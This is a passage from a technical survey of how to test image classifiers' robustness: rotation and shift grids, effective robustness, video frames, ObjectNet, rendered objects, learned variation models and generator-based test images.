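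| 18 | 6 | 3 | 0.748 |

With six changes, covering all six groups instead of two raised the correlation from 0.668 to 0.716. This gain is modest but takes no extra computing time, and six changes from six groups did almost as well as twelve from four. Among selections of twelve changes, those that covered all the groups evenly reached 0.740, while the most lopsided reached only 0.680. A test of rotations and shifts covers only one group, and the table has no row for that case. If the trend continues, the correlation for such a test would be below 0.668.

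ImageNet-V2 was an exception. The 18-change selections had a correlation of 0.785 with it, compared with 0.857 for the ImageNet-C benchmark and 0.920 for ImageNet-P, a related benchmark that counts how often a network changes its label during a sequence of slightly altered images. On average over the five test sets, ImageNet-C (0.702) and ImageNet-P (0.650) both did worse than the new selections. The team had no explanation for the exception.

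### Correcting for standard accuracy

Differences in standard accuracy may explain part of it. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. Among the 78 networks with ordinary training, accuracy on the usual test set predicted accuracy on the new photographs in ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly. A higher ImageNet-V2 score may therefore show only that a network is more accurate in general.

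To separate the two, the team defined effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is standard accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new test set, and $\beta$ is the accuracy on the new set that one would expect from an ordinary network with the same standard accuracy. The team got $\beta$ by fitting a line through the results of the ordinary networks. In the paper's example, one network falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new set, but it loses 14 points and the first only 5. If ordinary networks with these standard accuracies scored 70% and 78% on the new set, the effective robustness of the two would be 5 and -2 points.

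Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, which they consider fair only for comparing networks with similar standard accuracy. They write that their networks met this condition, but these range from a ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt-101 trained with extra data. Taori and colleagues list standard accuracies of 69.76% and 84.18% for these two designs. More accurate networks also tend to lose less accuracy on ImageNet-V2, so standard accuracy could explain part of the high correlations.

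After the correction, little of the link remained. Among networks with special training, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to synthetic corruptions, such as noise, blur and weather, and -0.05 with resistance to pixel attacks. On ObjectNet, the two correlations were -0.01 and -0.26. Robustness to corruptions was a better predictor of effective robustness on still frames from videos, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.52 on two test sets.

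Some individual corruptions correlated more strongly with ImageNet-V2 than the average over all corruptions did, but not reliably. The correlation for brightness was 0.56 with ready-made altered images but 0.34 with images the team altered using its own program. A ResNet-50 trained on brightened images did not benefit either, with an effective robustness of -0.28 points on ImageNet-V2.

Training on much more data was the clearest exception to the general pattern, improving effective robustness by up to about 2 points on ImageNet-V2. But the gains were inconsistent, and a network trained on 300 million images from Google's internal collection had an effective robustness of -0.23 points.

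### Training on the tested family

Engineers can raise a model's score on rotated and shifted images by training it on such images. Engstrom and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the first, they applied a random rotation and shift to each training image. In the second, called worst-of-10 training, they trained the network on the worst of ten random variants of each image, which took about six times as long as standard training.

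| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.62% | 2.80% | 75.96% | 31.42% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90.02% | 58.90% | 65.96% | 32.90% |
| Worst of 10 | 91.34% | 69.17% | 76.14% | 52.76% |

The trained networks did better still when they classified several randomly rotated and shifted copies of each picture and returned the most common answer. Together with worst-of-10 training, this brought worst-case accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

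These gains are real for rotated and shifted pictures, although the earlier tests with mirrored fill showed that some of them depend on the black border fill. But they make the score a poor sign of robustness to anything else. None of the 213 conditions that Taori and colleagues used involved rotations or shifts, but four of their 204 networks were ResNet-18s trained on rotated and shifted images with code from Engstrom's team. The table compares these four with a plain ResNet-18.

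| ResNet-18 training | Standard accuracy | Effective robustness, ImageNet-V2 | Accuracy under corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 69.76% | 0.46 points | 35.01% |
| Random, up to 30 degrees | 68.88% | 0.19 points | 32.88% |
| Random, up to 40 degrees | 68.35% | 0.73 points | 31.87% |
| Worst of 10, up to 30 degrees | 69.13% | 0.72 points | 34.06% |
| Worst of 10, up to 40 degrees | 68.60% | -0.05 points | 32.24% |

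Training on rotations and shifts didn't consistently improve accuracy on new photographs, and it slightly lowered accuracy under corruptions. Lower standard accuracy doesn't fully explain the drop under corruptions, because the plain network kept 50% of its accuracy there, while the other four kept between 47% and 49%.

Training on a single corruption also often fails to carry over to others. In the same comparison, a ResNet-50 trained on foggy pictures averaged 37.9% over all the corruptions, including fog, compared with 42.13% for one without this training. Training on four corruptions raised the average to 51.8%.

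### When training does carry over

Training on one change helps with another when the altered pictures look alike. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured this likeness with the output of a network's second-to-last layer. For a change $t$, they averaged the difference it makes to this output over many pictures and called the result $f(t)$. The distance between a training method and a test corruption is then

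$$d = \min_{a} \big\|\, f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \,\big\|$$

where $a$ runs over a large sample of the changes made in training and $c$ over examples of the corruption. The formula uses the closest training change rather than the average one because a network needs only a few similar examples. When the team trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels), errors on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

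In one study, researchers combined nine basic image changes in all 512 possible ways, trained a CIFAR-10 network on each combination and tested it on 15 corruptions. Networks tended to do better on corruptions that resembled their training changes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between a network's error and the distance from its training changes to the corruption was above 0.6. Brightness was one of the exceptions.

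Changes from different families can also look alike. Networks trained on geometric changes did much better than the baseline on motion blur, although none had been trained on motion blur. The training program sometimes laid several shifted copies of a picture over each other, which looks like blur. Removing the test corruption from the training list therefore doesn't guarantee an independent test, because a similar change may remain.

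When Mintun and colleagues tested models on new corruptions that look unlike those in ImageNet-C, training methods designed for robustness lost a significant part of their advantage. Some still beat the baseline, so part of their improvement was general. An evaluator can make the same check by asking which image changes the developer used in training and adding a test that resembles none of them.

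### Pixel noise and spatial changes

Robustness to small pixel changes doesn't carry over to rotations and shifts either. Engstrom and colleagues tested networks trained on the worst pixel changes within a norm ball. On CIFAR-10, this training raised accuracy on the grid only from 2.80% to 6.02% and lowered accuracy on one random variant from 60.93% to 58.33%.

On MNIST, the pixel-trained network did far worse than the standard one on the full grid (see the section on searching). Nearly all of this gap seems to involve shifts. With shifts alone, the pixel-trained network's worst-case accuracy was 34.13%, compared with 89.80% for the standard network. With rotations alone, the two were about equal (72.03% and 70.98%). A test on pixel noise would have ranked the two networks in the opposite order. When pixel and spatial changes were combined, the losses roughly added up, which also suggests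 the two weaknesses are largely separate.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that robustness to pixel noise and robustness to movement unavoidably conflict in a simple task with two classes. Each input is a grid of numbers, one of which is a strong clue to the class, while the rest are very weak clues. Moving the picture by up to 3 pixels in each direction can put the strong clue in any of 49 places, hidden among the weak ones. A classifier that relies on the strong clue can withstand pixel noise but fails when the clue moves. A classifier that adds up the weak clues instead withstands the movement, but noise twice as large as the weak clues' average size can reverse them all.

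The label of a real photograph doesn't depend on one pixel, so the proof doesn't show that every network faces this trade-off. Worst-of-10 training on CIFAR-10 lowered standard accuracy only slightly, but that result doesn't show how the training affected robustness to pixel noise.

### Studies of newer models

The networks in these comparisons date from 2021 or earlier. Many later models learned from billions of pictures collected from the web, including blurred, noisy and heavily compressed ones. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests such models on unfamiliar changes. They tested 58 models on ImageNet-C and on six new, deliberately artificial distortions, such as covering the object with stickers or rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures. Scores on ImageNet-C levelled off near the top, but the same models differed widely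 on the new distortions.

Training on the new distortions also greatly improved accuracy on them. One large vision transformer rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, while its accuracy on unaltered pictures hardly changed (99.8% before and 99.2% after).

A model's earlier exposure to blur matters only when its score on blurred images is used to predict how it handles other kinds of variation. It isn't a problem for someone whose camera takes blurry pictures. Web pictures presumably also include many tilted and off-centre photographs, so the same caution applies to rotations and shifts, although Li and colleagues did not test this.

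The best models in that study matched or beat the best human participants on the new distortions, so broad training may well bring some general robustness. But the distortions are too artificial to show how these models handle ordinary weather or lighting.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 models that answer questions about pictures, under 133 settings. In its main comparison of nine models on MMBench, a set of general visual questions, a weak frosted-glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, and strong darkening by only 1.6. Resampling and warping the picture lowered accuracy the most, by up to 34 points, while most of the mild changes had almost no effect. If the tested family is one of the harmful ones, the average score on it will underestimate accuracy under natural variation as a whole ($A < B$ in the formula above).

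Flipping the images vertically lowered scores by 10.3 points. Part of this drop may not reflect a weakness in the models. A flip makes text hard to read, and it changes the correct answer to questions about which object is above another, but the team kept the original answers.

Different models also had different weaknesses. Strong shot noise, the grain of a photograph taken in poor light, lowered the score of Google's Gemma model by 12.9 points and that of Alibaba's Qwen models by 5.12. On the error measure from ImageNet-C, InternVL3.5-14B ranked seventh of nine on MMBench but first on MMMU-Pro, a set of harder, professional-level questions. Its first place is not clear evidence of robustness, because the measure doesn't correct for standard accuracy and this model also had the highest accuracy on the unaltered MMMU-Pro pictures.

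Two other studies suggest that the ranking of image classifiers can depend on the variation tested. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) found that vision transformers with different training ranked differently on ImageNet-C than on unaltered photographs and drawings from other sources. The comparison used one training run per method, so the difference may be partly due to chance. *CNS-Bench* found that the ranking of models can also change with the strength of a single kind of alteration, such as loss of contrast.

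These studies support the older finding that a score on one kind of change only weakly predicts scores on others. They don't repeat the large comparison by Taori and colleagues, so they give no updated correlation, and none measures how well rotation scores predict scores on other changes.

### What a narrow test is good for

A test on rotations and shifts still finds real failures. A classifier that mistakes a bird for an airplane when the camera tilts by 10 degrees is a problem for anyone whose camera may tilt, even if it handles fog well. If a safety requirement allows no failures, one such error is enough to reject the classifier without testing other kinds of variation.

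Narrow tests also make it easier to find the cause of a failure. Azulay and Weiss could trace label changes to the responses that networks skip when downsampling because they moved pictures by a single pixel and changed little else. Two real photographs of the same bird usually differ in light, distance and background as well, so a failure on the second could have many explanations. With rotations, border fill and interpolation may also cause failures, but an evaluator can vary these separately.

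An engineer can also run a fixed grid before and after changing a network to see whether the change helped with tilted pictures. Taori and colleagues call synthetic changes a good starting point because these have exact definitions and are easy to apply to any picture. They also warn against reading their results as a case for giving up research on synthetic changes.

An evaluator interested in more than rotations and shifts will usually learn more by adding other families of variation than by refining the grid. One test each for blur, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour would cover four more of the groups that Laugros and colleagues found. Testing 50 variants from each of these four families takes 200 runs per image, about a quarter of the 775 runs for the original grid.

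## Variants taken from video, rendered scenes and generative models

Evaluators can use video, staged photographs, 3D models or generative models to get variants in which, for example, a bird turns to face the camera or is lit from behind. Rotations, blurs and fog filters can't produce these variants because they only change the pixels of an existing picture. Whatever the source, someone still has to confirm that the label applies to each variant.

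### Neighbouring video frames

A video camera takes about 30 pictures a second of the same scene, and the small changes in angle, distance and focus between them are real. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) built two test sets from such frames, one from an ImageNet video collection and one from YouTube clips. From each video they picked a random frame, called the anchor, and took the ten frames before it and the ten after, which is about 0.3 seconds in each direction at the usual frame rate.

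Even frames this close together can look different if the camera or the object moves quickly, so four expert reviewers compared 71,660 frames with their anchors. They viewed one pair at a time because people easily overlook changes in a longer series. They rejected frames with a wrong label or a significant change in motion, background or blur, as well as pairs in which a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one frame. About 81% of the frames passed, which left 57,897 frames in 3,139 sets. The reviewers also corrected the labels of 41% of the accepted YouTube anchors.

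The team measured worst-case accuracy, so an anchor counts as correct only if the classifier labels all of its roughly 20 accepted frames correctly. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 67.5% on the anchors of the first set and 52.5% on the worst nearby frames. A ResNet-152 with further training on video frames fell from 84.8% to 70.2% on the first set and from 92.9% to 84.7% on the YouTube set. The paper's summary gives median drops of 16 and 10 points for the two sets, but the medians of its individual results are about 17 and 15, so the 10-point figure seems too low.

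The reviewers' work reduced these losses only slightly. Without it, the ResNet-152's drop on the first set would have been 16.2 points instead of 14.4, so most of the failures occur on frames that people consider similar. The scoring rule matters more. A concurrent study by Gu and colleagues found a loss of only about 3 points for frames up to 0.3 seconds away, mainly because it scored frames at one fixed distance from the anchor instead of using the worst result from about 20 frames.

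Adjacent frames cover only small changes, because a third of a second is too short for day to turn to night or for an animal to move to a different setting. The reviewers also discarded frames with strong motion or blur, although people could probably still recognise the object in many of them. Frames from the same moment are so similar that the precision of the score depends on the number of videos. With 1,109 videos in the first set, the margin of error is about 3 points either way.

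Video also brings its own biases, because the clips show what people choose to film and the two sets draw on collections with only 30 and 22 broad classes. Compression may cause some of the failures too. When Shankar's team left out one type of compressed frame, the ResNet-152's drop shrank from 14.6 to 10.2 points, although only 415 anchors remained.

### Photographs taken to order

An evaluator can get larger changes in real photographs by asking people to stage them. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid 5,982 online workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. For each picture, a program randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three camera viewpoints and one of 50 object rotations. The worker's phone showed an animated box rotating to the required pose, then laid the box over the camera image as a guide. Workers could match the pose to within about 20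 degrees.

The ObjectNet team checked every photograph by hand and kept 50,000 of 95,824. Many of the rejected pictures showed an object on a screen, because the worker did not own the object itself. The checkers rejected pictures only for clear violations, to avoid removing objects that were merely hard to recognise. Seven people who labelled ObjectNet pictures were right about 95% of the time.

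Six networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet pictures of the same 113 classes. Barbu's team attribute much of this gap to the three controlled properties. They report that a ResNet-152's score differed between the best and worst settings by 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint.

These differences are weaker evidence than they seem, because the team ranked the settings from best to worst separately for each class before averaging. Ranking creates a gap even if the setting has no effect. For a class with 160 photographs and an accuracy of 30%, chance alone would produce a gap of about 15 points between the best and worst of four backgrounds. The overall drop does not depend on this ranking, but it does not show which property caused the drop.

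*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) offers another explanation, that the team ran the classifiers on whole cluttered scenes instead of on the part of the picture that contained the object. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) adds that ImageNet pictures are less cluttered, and recommends labelling every object in each ObjectNet picture so that a classifier that answers "table" for a teapot on a table would not count as wrong.

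ObjectNet also has no original picture to compare a variant with. Different workers photographed different teapots in different kitchens, so the score measures how well a model recognises a class under varied conditions, not how well it handles variants of one image. The objects are all small enough to move and safe to handle, and nobody controlled the lighting.

### Pasted objects and 3D models

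A test can keep an object constant by pasting the same cutout into many pictures. *SI-Score* (Yung, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) contains 611,608 pictures, made by pasting 614 objects cut from photographs onto 867 uncluttered backgrounds. One part of the set varies the object's size from 1% to 100% of the picture in steps of 1%. Another places it at 441 positions, and a third rotates it in steps of 20 degrees.

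This method rotates only the object and leaves the background upright. The result looks like a chair that has tipped over, whereas rotating the whole picture imitates a tilted camera. The method produces no black corners, but it leaves cut edges and light that may not match the background. It also rotates the object only within the image plane, so it never shows the back of the chair.

The team inspected the cut-outs and backgrounds, then assumed that each object kept its label at every size and position. That assumption is doubtful at the extremes, because an object that fills 1% of a picture 224 pixels wide is only about 22 pixels across, and as little as a quarter of an object may be visible near a corner.

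To reduce the effect of artificial pasting, Yung's team compared each network's accuracy at a given position with its highest accuracy at any position. By this measure, vision transformers did much better than comparable convolutional networks when the object was near the edge. A CLIP model was less sensitive to position than a ResNet-50 that was over 10 points more accurate on ImageNet. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), which introduced the dataset, found that networks trained on larger datasets were less sensitive to position, rotation and size.

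*Objaverse* (2022) presents a large library of 3D models, which can show an object from any side, and a test that renders 12 pictures of each object from random directions on a plain background. The test measures the share of all pictures that CLIP models label correctly and the share of objects they label correctly in at least one of the 12 pictures. The second score was much higher, which *Objaverse* interprets as a sign that the models depend on standard views.

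The gap between the two scores would be large even if direction did not matter. A model with a 30% chance of labeling each picture correctly, independently of the others and whatever the direction, would get at least one of 12 pictures right for 98.6% of objects ($1 - 0.7^{12}$). Plotting accuracy against angle would show more directly which views cause errors.

*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* describes a more controlled design. The researchers first placed each object in a natural pose, then rendered 180 pictures with the object randomly rotated around all three axes against a grey background. In a separate set, they kept the object still and rotated the background in steps of 2 degrees. If a network fails on the first set but not on the second, the object's pose is the more likely cause.

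Rendering software can also move the lamps or change the camera, and the same settings give the same picture every time. But somebody has to build a 3D model for every object, which limits the number of classes. *CNS-Bench* notes that snow and other weather are very hard to model this way.

### Learned models of variation

If nobody can write a formula for a change, a neural network may be able to learn it from examples. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), uses the same notation for changes with a known formula and learned changes. A model of natural variation is a function $G(x, \delta)$ that takes a picture $x$ and parameters $\delta$ from an allowed range $\Delta$ and returns an altered picture. For rotation, $G$ is the formula given earlier, $\delta$ is the angle and $\Delta$ might run from -30 to 30 degrees. In a learned model, $G$ is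 a network and $\delta$ is a short list of numbers whose meaning can only be found by looking at their effects. Robey steps through $\Delta$ on a grid to see which numbers change properties such as brightness or background colour. An evaluator can search $\Delta$ with random draws or a grid, as with angles.

Wong and Kolter define a learned set of variants in a similar way:

$$S(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \|z\| \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

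This is also a norm ball, but it limits the size of $z$, a list of numbers that describes the change, rather than the difference between pixels. During training, one network encodes the change between an original picture and an altered version of it as $z$, and a second network, $g$, learns to rebuild the altered version from the original and $z$. After training, $g$ can apply new values of $z$ to new pictures. Training requires matching pairs of pictures, whereas Robey's earlier work learned from two separate collections without matching pairs.

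Pairs also allow a direct check of whether the learned set contains real variants. The evaluator holds back some pairs $(x, \tilde{x})$ during training, then finds the closest picture to $\tilde{x}$ that the model can produce:

$$\min_{\|z\| \le \varepsilon} d\big(g(z, x), \tilde{x}\big)$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two pictures. If this error is large, the set is missing a real variant. Wong and Kolter add a second check, the average error for random values of $z$, which shows whether the model produces real variants often enough to be useful for sampling.

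They tried both checks on three kinds of change. For rotated, shifted and skewed digits, the error was 0.11 for the closest picture and 0.54 for a random one. For CIFAR-10 corruptions such as fog and blur, the errors were 0.005 and 0.029, and for lighting changes they were 0.006 and 0.049. The lighting model learned from real photographs of about a thousand scenes, each taken under 25 lighting conditions. The CIFAR-10 model learned from pictures corrupted by a program, so at best it imitates simulated fog.

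The first check can't detect a set that is too large, because a set containing every possible picture would pass with an error of zero. The second check partly guards against this, but neither check shows that every picture in the set keeps its label, and a worst-case search may pick the pictures that don't. The held-back pairs also come from the same collection as the training pairs, so if that collection has no scenes photographed at sunset, the model may be unable to produce a sunset and still pass both checks.

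The radius $\varepsilon$ plays the same part as the range of angles, but it is harder to interpret. Wong and Kolter used three radii, 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which correspond to the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the encoded corruptions. A standard CIFAR-10 network got 95.2% of unaltered pictures right and 67.0% of ordinary corrupted ones. Its worst-case accuracy was 20.1% at the smallest radius and 10.1% at the largest. A network trained on the worst pictures from the learned set scored 72.1% and 55.6%. (For the middle radius, the paper's text gives 17.8% for plain training on corrupted pictures, but its table gives 37.2%.)

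### Image generators

General-purpose image generators can already produce snow, so the evaluator needs no paired images. *Benchmarking Robustness to Text-Guided Corruptions* (2023) used text prompts to change the weather, colour, texture, context or drawing style of ImageNet pictures. The prompts differed between groups of classes, because a metal texture makes sense for a tool but not for an animal. For *ImageNet-D* (2024), Zhang, Pan and colleagues generated pictures of objects with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials. These pictures reduced the tested models' accuracy by up to 60%, but the team set out to make hard pictures, so the figure is not an average over natural variation.

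A prompt such as "in snow" doesn't control the amount of snow, and the new picture may show a different bird. *CNS-Bench* addresses both problems with sliders, which are small add-ons to the generator Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained separately for each combination of 100 classes and 14 changes. Each slider shifts the generator's output from, for example, "a picture of a hen" towards "a picture of a hen in heavy snow", and a number $s$ sets the strength of the shift. The slider is off during the first quarter of the generation steps, when the generator sets the overall layout, so the hen keeps roughly the same shape and position as the snow increases.

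An evaluator can use a slider to find a classifier's failure point, the smallest $s$ at which it gives a wrong answer. For a ResNet-50, failures increased gradually with snow, but many cartoon pictures failed at about the same strength. Of the 14 changes, only the six kinds of bad weather count as natural variants. The other eight are styles such as cartoon, tattoo or plush toy, which no camera would produce from a real hen.

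Pushing a slider too far can erase the hen from the picture, so the researchers built a filter that compares each picture with the class name and with the unaltered version. On pictures that people had labelled, the filter removed 88% of those that no longer showed the class and 12% of those that still did. In a user study, about 1% of the pictures that passed the filter were still invalid. Judging by the generation settings, the researchers made about 420,000 pictures, of which they published 192,168.

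This filter may favour classifiers built on CLIP and DINOv2, which the benchmark also ranks, because it uses those two models to check whether a picture still shows the class. If the models misclassify a valid picture, the filter is more likely to remove it, and the classifiers built on them then avoid an error that would have counted against them. An evaluator could test for this by comparing the benchmark's rankings with rankings on a few hundred pictures checked by people instead of the filter.

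Editors that take a real photograph and an instruction fail differently, often changing more than they should. *SafetyPairs* (2025) reports that an editor unnecessarily altered a flag while changing something else in the picture. The researchers caught such errors with automatic questions about the picture's content, then had people check the remaining pictures. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses the newer editors FLUX.2 and Gemini Image with a stricter check. A program marks the region that should change, then requires enough change inside it and little outside. This check works for adding a hat to a person, but not for adding rain or dusk, which should change the whole picture.

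Image edits can preserve nearly all labels and still remove important objects. In *DILLEMA* (2025), which combines image generators with language models, people judged that only 1 of 300 edited ImageNet pictures had lost its label, so the true rate is probably below 2%. In edited driving scenes, they judged that roads survived in 98.9% of cases and pedestrians in 84.6%. The pedestrian figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 13 usable answers, but a missing pedestrian changes what the car should do. A test that kept the original answer would penalise a car for correctly driving on.

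Some recent programs use a generator to search for failures instead of sampling variants. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* describes HyNeA, which generates a picture from random noise, then repeatedly adjusts the generator until the classifier outputs a chosen wrong label. A penalty on the pixel difference keeps the result close to the first picture. The paper reports that HyNeA found 20 to 100% more relevant failures than two earlier methods in a similar running time, and that people rated HyNeA's pictures up to 90% more realistic.

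Searches of this kind show that failures exist, but the number found is little guide to how often they would occur in camera images. HyNeA also starts from an ImageNet picture only if the classifier under test recognises its class, so it leaves out objects that the classifier already misses. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) alters a given picture towards other classes, which makes the picture's true class more likely to change. The paper reports that many of the altered pictures stayed close to the originals in a network's internal representation, but this does not replace asking people what the pictures show.

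### Comparing the sources

The table compares these sources with rotation and translation.

| Source | Parameters | Realism | Label check | Repeatability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and translation | Angle and two shifts, set exactly | Plausible movement, artificial borders and blur | Usually none | Exact, if fill and interpolation are known | Under a millisecond per variant |
| Video frames | Only the distance in time | Real, but small changes | People review each pair | Fixed set of frames | Reviewing every frame |
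| Staged photographs | Pose, room and viewpoint, set roughly | Real, but indoors | People check each picture | Fixed set; new photographs would differ | About 50 cents in wages per picture kept |
| Pasted or rendered objects | Size, position and pose, set exactly | Cut edges or plain backgrounds | Once per object | Exact, with the same files and software | Low per picture, high per new class |
| Learned models | A few numbers without fixed meaning | As good as the training examples | Held-back pairs test coverage, not labels | Exact, with the same network | Collecting examples and training |
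| Image generators | A prompt or slider | Often convincing, with unrequested changes | Automatic filter and a human sample | Needs the same model, settings and random seed | About 44 seconds of GPU time per picture kept |

The 50-cent figure comes from ObjectNet's estimate of 1.5 minutes per photograph at 10 dollars an hour, and excludes the cost of checking. The 44-second figure is for *CNS-Bench* and is mostly time spent training the sliders, which anyone can now reuse.

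Rotation and translation are the cheapest methods and give the most control, while real photographs avoid artificial borders and generator errors. An evaluator can use a small set of real variants to check a large set of cheap ones. *CNS-Bench* includes such a comparison, using a ResNet-50 trained on real photographs of ten kinds of object. The network's accuracy stayed at around 95% under light generated snow, rain and fog. It fell as the generated weather got worse, but remained higher than on real photographs taken in bad weather. The researchers suspect that the real photographs also differed in quality, size and noise. The generated weather may simply have been easier, and the comparison can't separate these explanations because the two sets show different scenes.

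The owner of a doorbell camera could make a cleaner comparison by photographing a few hundred objects with the camera level, photographing them again with it tilted by 10 degrees, and rotating the level photographs by 10 degrees in software. If the classifier's accuracy is about the same on the tilted and rotated photographs, software rotations are a reasonable substitute for that camera at that angle. If accuracy is clearly lower on the rotated photographs, the black corners or the interpolation probably caused some of the failures.
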